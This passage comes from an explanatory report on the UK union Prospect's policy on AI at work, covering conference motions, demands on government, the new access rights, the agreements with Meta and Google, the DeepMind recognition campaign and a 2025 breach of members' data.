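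The Channel Four motion goes furthest. It calls for a law that would let workers refuse to use generative AI and would require their explicit consent (Prospect, 2026). It also requires the union to help members negotiate contracts that protect them from compulsory replacement by AI and pay them fairly, and to set up a task force on generative AI in creative work. Its examples of the skills at stake include editing, design and running social media accounts. It is unclear whether a programmer could use the same right to refuse a coding assistant.

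A right to refuse AI software could protect a staff editor from discipline, but it would not stop the employer from giving the work to a colleague who uses it. It would help freelancers even less, since a producer who wants AI on the next project can hire somebody else. The motion's contractual protections may therefore matter more than the opt-out, at least where Bectu has an agreement that could include them.

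The BT Business branch defined digital sovereignty as control over digital systems and data without reliance on foreign companies or foreign law. In its full reasoning, which Prospect (2026) published before the conference, the branch argued that Britain depends too heavily on a few suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon, and that employers increasingly use worker data to justify restructuring, faster work and job losses. The motion instructs the NEC to campaign for protections so that worker data "cannot be used as a tool against workers" and is "governed collectively". Prospect has wanted collective control over data since 2020, but the demand that data not be used against workers is broader than before. Few employers would accept that demand literally, because it could rule out using attendance records in a disciplinary case.

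Another emergency motion, from the Joint Nature Conservation Committee branch, concerned badly paid workers in poorer countries who label data and moderate disturbing content for AI companies. The committee that manages the conference agenda advised against debating it, ruling that it was not an emergency because the events had happened before the deadline for ordinary motions.

### Where members' interests differ

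Some members want more AI at work, or at least more help using it, while others want to avoid it. The civil servants in the 2025 survey worried about missing out on training. The education group wants teachers and pupils to master AI. Most of the creative workers in Bectu's survey had no plans to use AI.

In principle the union can support both, by campaigning for training for those who want it and a right of refusal for those who don't. That becomes harder when one member's work affects another's job. Researchers at Adastral Park improve automated customer service, and BT expects automation to help it employ fewer people. The BT branches have not asked Prospect to oppose the technology outright, which would mean opposing some of its own members' work. The BT Business motion of 2024 welcomed AI's ability to take over mundane tasks and expressed hope for hundreds of new jobs in developing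 and managing it.

Nearly all these members can agree that employers should involve workers before introducing AI. They also share an interest in openness about training data. The Tech Workers Branch wants this openness so that workers can check a system for bias and other harms, and Bectu's members would benefit because it could show whether a company had used their work. But agreeing on involvement doesn't settle the harder question of what the union should do when workers have been involved and still disagree with each other.

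Branches where AI mainly assists experts have said less about it. They may well have voted for the AI motions at the 2026 conference, but their own motions were on other subjects. The Met Office branch proposed motions on pension contributions, subscriptions and paid leave for carers. The air traffic controllers wanted to stop economic regulators from interfering in their terms of employment, and the National Physical Laboratory branch wanted more publicity for the union.

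### How much had members seen of the union's AI work?

The Telecoms branch thought the union was not communicating enough about AI. Its motion praised the union's "excellent and systematic communications" on other topics, such as pay, and asked for the same on AI, through written reports and webinars. The request covered existing policy as well as anything new, which implies that representatives in one of the industries most exposed to AI could not easily tell what had come of the 2024 decisions.

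The NEC had surveyed civil servants, joined a TUC working group that produced a toolkit on generative AI for union representatives, and begun a project with academics to collect members' experiences. But much of its work was partnerships and submissions to government, which most members would never come across. Its written answer to the Tech Workers Branch, which had submitted the most detailed of the 2024 motions, was one line referring readers to its reports on resolutions 35 to 37. Those resolutions concern psychological safety, health and safety representatives and subscription rates, so the NEC presumably meant the other three AI motions, numbers 41 to 43.

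Members also found it hard to follow progress on subjects other than AI. Two other branches, UKAEA (the fusion energy research body) and North West Freelance, submitted motions calling for regular updates on everything that conference passes. North West Freelance complained that branches learned what had happened to their motions only every two years. Prospect's *References Back to Conference documents* (2026) records that the agenda committee ruled both motions out of order because fixed reporting deadlines would require changing the union's rules. Delegates passed the Telecoms motion, which set no deadlines.

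Clancy (2026) more or less accepted the criticism in *Prospect National Conference 2026*, writing that the four AI motions had moved the union into a "more front-foot posture" and required it to communicate more with members. The union would step up its campaigning on AI, and members could expect to hear more about it "in the coming months".

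## What has Prospect asked for on AI, and what has it obtained?

Prospect wants a law requiring employers to consult workers before introducing AI. By early December 2026 it had an advisory seat in government and permission to speak to staff at Meta and Google. Neither company had recognised the union, and the two main laws passed since 2024 on employment and data had met none of its three headline demands on AI.

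### Clancy's case for consultation

Mike Clancy backed the plan that Keir Starmer's government adopted in January 2025 to spread AI through the economy and public services (Dunton, 2025, *Civil servants 'must have voice' in AI rollout, union chief says*). He saw "potentially large positives" for the civil service if AI took over routine tasks and left skilled staff more time for work that needs their expertise. But he said that for AI to work properly and safely, employers had to introduce it "in consultation with their workforce" rather than impose it. He wanted the government to set an example to other employers.

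Part of the argument for consultation is that workers know things about their jobs that managers and software suppliers don't, such as which tools are unsafe and which they would have to work around. This is persuasive for weather forecasters or air traffic engineers, whom the employer still needs. It is less useful when the employer wants fewer staff, as at BT. Consultation there might win retraining or better redundancy terms, but the union and the company would still want different things.

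Clancy has been blunter about this imbalance with other trade unionists. At a TUC event in April 2024 he called British law inadequate, particularly at "countering management prerogative, unilateral decision making". He also wanted a new generation of representatives who could discuss technology as confidently as company accounts. By January 2026 he was worried that employers would use AI to cut junior and graduate jobs, then run short of experienced staff some years later. The AI campaigning he promised after the June 2026 conference would use the union's "increasing influence in government".

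Prospect prefers to work in partnership with employers. In its evidence to MPs, *Employment Rights Bill* (2024), the union pointed to its joint publications with the CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers. It argued that good employers already follow most of the bill's principles, and that they need a law to stop worse employers from undercutting them.

In the same evidence, however, Prospect complained that the penalty for failing to consult on redundancies was so low that employers could budget for it, and gave P&O and Twitter as notorious examples. The Employment Rights Act 2025 raised the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay for each affected worker, but tribunals still award it only after an employer has failed to consult, when the jobs have usually gone.

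### Three demands on government

Prospect's main demand is for the AI and Employment Bill, a draft law the TUC published in April 2024. Prospect helped draft it as a member of the TUC's advisory committee, according to Prospect's *TUC launches draft AI Bill to ensure worker voice on AI* (2024). The bill focuses on decisions with serious consequences for workers, such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. Employers would have to assess the risks of an AI system before using it for such decisions, and consult workers and unions about it. Workers could get an explanation of a decision that went against them and have a person reconsider it. The bill would also ban harmful uses of software that is supposed to read workers' emotions, and give unions rights of their own to help regulate employers' use of AI.

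The duty to consult is the bill's most important change to current law because it would remove most of the discretion that data protection law leaves to employers, though it would not give workers a veto.

The union's policy page, Bectu's *AI and tech at work*, asks the government to do three things:

- implement the TUC's bill in full
- introduce a right to disconnect
- give workers ownership of their data

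The right to disconnect is already in the TUC's bill, so the first two demands overlap. Ownership of data is the most ambitious of the three and seems the least worked out. The proposal is that workers should agree to any data their employer collects about them, and should own it. But an employer has to keep some records, such as payroll, whether or not staff agree. For other data, an employer could put a consent clause in the contract, and few applicants would turn down a job over it. Individual ownership also fits awkwardly with the union's long-standing argument that workers need collective control.

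When Prospect wanted data itself, it asked for a weaker standard than prior agreement. Its 2024 evidence suggested that employers could share workers' email addresses with unions unless the workers opted out, which may be a reasonable way to let a union contact people.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 includes neither the TUC bill's duties on AI nor a right to disconnect. It also leaves out a requirement Labour promised before the 2024 election, that employers consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave workers no ownership of their data.

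### The AI and the Future of Work panel

The government appointed Clancy to an expert panel on AI and work in January 2026. The panel advises the AI and the Future of Work Unit, a new team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel* (2026). The unit monitors how AI affects jobs and the economy, advises on when new policies are needed, and leads a cross-government programme to prepare for those effects. The other members include the economists Diane Coyle and Daniel Susskind, Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work, and Naomi Weir of the CBI, a large employers' organisation.

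The panel can advise but cannot make rules or tell employers what to do. Its members offer "strategic insight" and help the unit work with outside organisations. The programme's stated principles include helping workers update their skills and "prioritising economic growth through AI adoption", but they don't include giving workers a say in how employers introduce AI, which is what Prospect most wants. When he joined, Clancy said that workers would benefit only if they had "a real voice in the process".

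Clancy has a second route into government as a non-executive board member at the Department for Business and Trade, which is responsible for employment law. Non-executives there advise ministers and challenge the department on its strategy, according to the government's profile, *Mike Clancy*.

### The new right of access

Prospect has gained more from the law on unions than from any law on AI. Until October 2026, a union without recognition could enter a workplace only if the employer agreed, according to *New rights for trade unions to access workplaces* by the law firm Burges Salmon. Since 30 October, an independent union has been able to request access to any employer with 21 or more workers, even if it has no members there. The right covers visits and digital contact, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The new trade union right of access* (2026).

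If the two sides cannot agree, the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) decides whether the union gets access and on what terms. According to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the committee is more likely to approve a request that follows model terms, which include weekly access and meetings with staff. Access agreements under the Act last for up to two years. An employer that keeps refusing access can be fined up to £500,000.

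The digital part matters a great deal for technology workers, and Prospect had lobbied for it. The original bill defined access as "physical entry" to a workplace. In its 2024 evidence, Prospect called this a crucial weakness, citing official figures that 13% of workers worked entirely from home and 28% partly from home. It added that some people would be afraid to let a manager see them talking to a union organiser. It wanted access to include email, intranets, online inductions and messaging systems such as Slack. The final Act does cover digital access, but other unions wanted this too, so Prospect can claim only some of the credit.

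Prospect also worried that employers would use national security as an excuse to keep unions out, which it said had happened at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Under the new rules, employers with sensitive sites may still have to allow less disruptive contact, such as online or off-site meetings, according to Lewis Silkin's *Trade union access rights* (2026).

### The agreements with Meta and Google

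In September 2026, more than a month before the new right took effect, Meta agreed to give Prospect access to about 5,000 British staff. *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta to open up access* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Prospect already had members at Meta, but this was its first formal agreement with the company. Under the agreement, the union can explain its work to staff and recruit them. Telecompaper's *Meta reaches voluntary access agreement with UK trade union* calls it Meta's first access agreement with any British union. Meta said the agreement gave employees curious about membership "a straightforward way" to find out more.

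Google followed on 2 November, three days after the law came into force. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) put the company's British workforce at more than 7,000. Prospect can contact these workers in person and online, and run sessions on union membership at Google's offices, including the King's Cross headquarters in London. Clancy said the agreement showed that the union could "successfully negotiate agreements with even the biggest global tech companies".

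Google gave a less flattering reason for its agreement with the union, which was "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation", according to Kelly (2026) in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. It also wanted to preserve its "respectful, direct dialogue" with employees, which does not suggest much enthusiasm for collective bargaining. Meta made its agreement earlier, but Parliament had already passed the Act, so refusing would probably have delayed access only briefly. The agreements are therefore better evidence that the new law works than that Prospect has much bargaining power at either company. Still, Prospect was quick to use the law, and it can now talk openly to some 12,000 people in an industry where few workers belong to unions.

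### From access to bargaining over AI

Prospect hopes to sign up enough members at Google to seek recognition, but it is still near the start of that process. Stan reported that recognition would give the union a say over pay, flexible working and the company's use of AI.

| Step | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreed September 2026 | Agreed November 2026 |
| Membership | Some members before the agreement | Recruiting |
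| Recognition | Not reached | Not reached |
| Bargaining over AI | Not reached | Not reached |

A company can recognise a union voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can apply to the CAC, which has traditionally accepted an application only if at least 10% of the workers the union wants to represent are members. If that group were the company's whole British workforce, the union would need about 500 members at Meta or 700 at Google. Prospect's entire Tech Workers Branch had about 3,000 members in autumn 2025. The Employment Rights Act allows for a lower threshold, and the union could also start with a smaller group, such as one office or department. It would still need to show majority support, usually in a ballot.

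Recognition would not guarantee negotiations about AI. When the CAC orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. A voluntary agreement can cover anything, so Prospect would do better to persuade Google to recognise it than to obtain an order. An order would still help indirectly, because it would give the union the usual rights to be consulted on large redundancies and on the safety of new technology.

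### DeepMind staff chose other unions

Staff at Google's AI research arm, DeepMind, are closer to recognition, but through other unions. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London offices voted 98% in favour of seeking voluntary recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). DeepMind's management refused on 19 May but agreed to continue talks through ACAS, the public conciliation service. The CWU and another union, Unite, applied to the CAC on 12 November. The staff ballot had not taken place by 1 December.

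The campaign at DeepMind is mostly about what customers do with the company's technology. In 2025 the company abandoned commitments that its workers' skills would not go into weapons or surveillance tools, and the campaign then grew. The staff want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Organisers told Steinhorn, for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), that the Israeli military's use of the technology in Gaza had prompted much of the campaign. They hope more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote, though the union needs only more votes for recognition than against.

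According to the organisers, DeepMind argues that bargaining can cover only matters such as holiday pay and hours, not which contracts staff work on. If the unions win recognition through the CAC, this will be a serious obstacle, and they may have to rely on informal leverage instead. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reported that the company is very worried about losing them. Prospect's potential members at Google would face the same legal limit, and many of them are probably easier to replace.

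Google described its agreement with Prospect as covering "Google UK's employees", so it is not limited to DeepMind and does not settle who will represent DeepMind's staff. Recognising one union does not automatically prevent another from getting access to the same workplace. But if the CWU and Unite win recognition, Prospect could not normally use the CAC to gain it for the same group.

Prospect's own demands on AI are mainly about what employers do to their workers, with little on military uses of the technology. The union has a Defence sector, and Prospect reported that its June 2026 conference passed a motion supporting more investment in defence and security while resisting cuts elsewhere in government. In LabourList's *Labour has work to do to regain the trust of Prospect members* (2026), Clancy called on the government to publish an ambitious defence investment plan as soon as possible.

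### Is Clancy too close to Labour?

A Prospect member writing for the Socialist Party, a small party to the left of Labour, complained of Clancy's "grovelling praise" for Starmer's government and said it contradicted the union's claim to be politically independent.

"Grovelling" is hard to reconcile with what Clancy has said in public, though he has tried to work with Labour. He sits on government bodies by ministers' invitation, and in March 2025 he wrote to Starmer pledging to help reform the civil service. *Union chief pledges to work with PM on civil service reform* (Dunton, 2025) reported that the letter also objected to the idea that regulators are "blockers" of growth. In May 2026 Clancy accused the government of "lazy attacks on civil servants" and said that many of the union's public sector members had moved away from Labour. Prospect published a version of this argument as *Our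 members are not going to listen to Labour again*, which said that few members had seen any tangible effect from the government's industrial strategy.

At the June conference Clancy warned delegates against "political factionalism and turning inwards". That is an argument for concentrating on recruitment and bargaining, but it doesn't really answer the critics, who could reasonably ask what his good relations with ministers have achieved on AI. The Employment Rights Act is a substantial gain for unions in general, but the government has not adopted the TUC's AI bill, and Clancy has been more outspoken in defending civil servants than in pressing ministers to adopt it.

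### The breach of members' data

Critics also fault the leadership over a cyberattack on Prospect's servers in June 2025. The attack was especially embarrassing because the union had spent five years telling employers to take better care of workers' data.

Clancy told members about the security incident on 19 June. *IT security incident* (Clancy, 2025) said that the union had called in outside experts and reported the incident to the data protection regulator (the ICO), and that it was working with the police. The notice did not say that anyone had taken members' data, and told members they did not need to do anything.

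Prospect sent members the details only in October. It told them by email that the attackers had accessed names, contact details, dates of birth, employers and job titles, along with ethnicity, faith, disability and sexual orientation where members had provided them. In some cases the attackers had also accessed bank account numbers and sort codes, according to teiss' *Prospect Union warns members after cyberattack exposes sensitive personal data*. Clancy apologised and said the union had no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

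SC Media's *Data breach impacts UK trade union* noted that the union did not say how many people were affected. Press estimates range from a majority of members to as many as 160,000 people. Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, gave a firmer local figure of about 3,000 residents in *Joint investigation launched into Prospect breach*. *Cyber-Attack On Bectu’s Parent Union Sparks UK National Security Concerns* (Dissent, 2025) relayed a report by the entertainment news site Deadline of fears for national security, because Prospect has members in sensitive jobs. Even without the bank details, a list that connects names and home contact details to employers such as AWE could be useful to a hostile state.

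The Socialist Party's writer accused Prospect of failing for four months to inform members properly. The union did announce the incident in June and said its investigation was at an early stage. But a member who read that notice had no particular reason to watch their bank account or to worry that someone knew their sexual orientation. Whether the delay was justified depends largely on when Prospect learned what the attackers had taken.

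On 18 December 2025 the ICO (2025) announced a joint investigation with the regulators of Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. They are examining how much data the attack exposed, what harm it could cause, and whether Prospect had adequate security, met its duties to notify people, and did enough at the start to reduce the risks. The ICO stressed it had not concluded that Prospect broke the law.

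Prospect (2025) replied the same day that it was "deeply sorry" for any impact on members. It had given regulators and the police its full investigation report, and its National Executive Committee had commissioned an independent review of the union's cyber security. Affected members could get a year of free credit monitoring if they signed up by 30 December. The regulators do not appear to have published a result by early December 2026.
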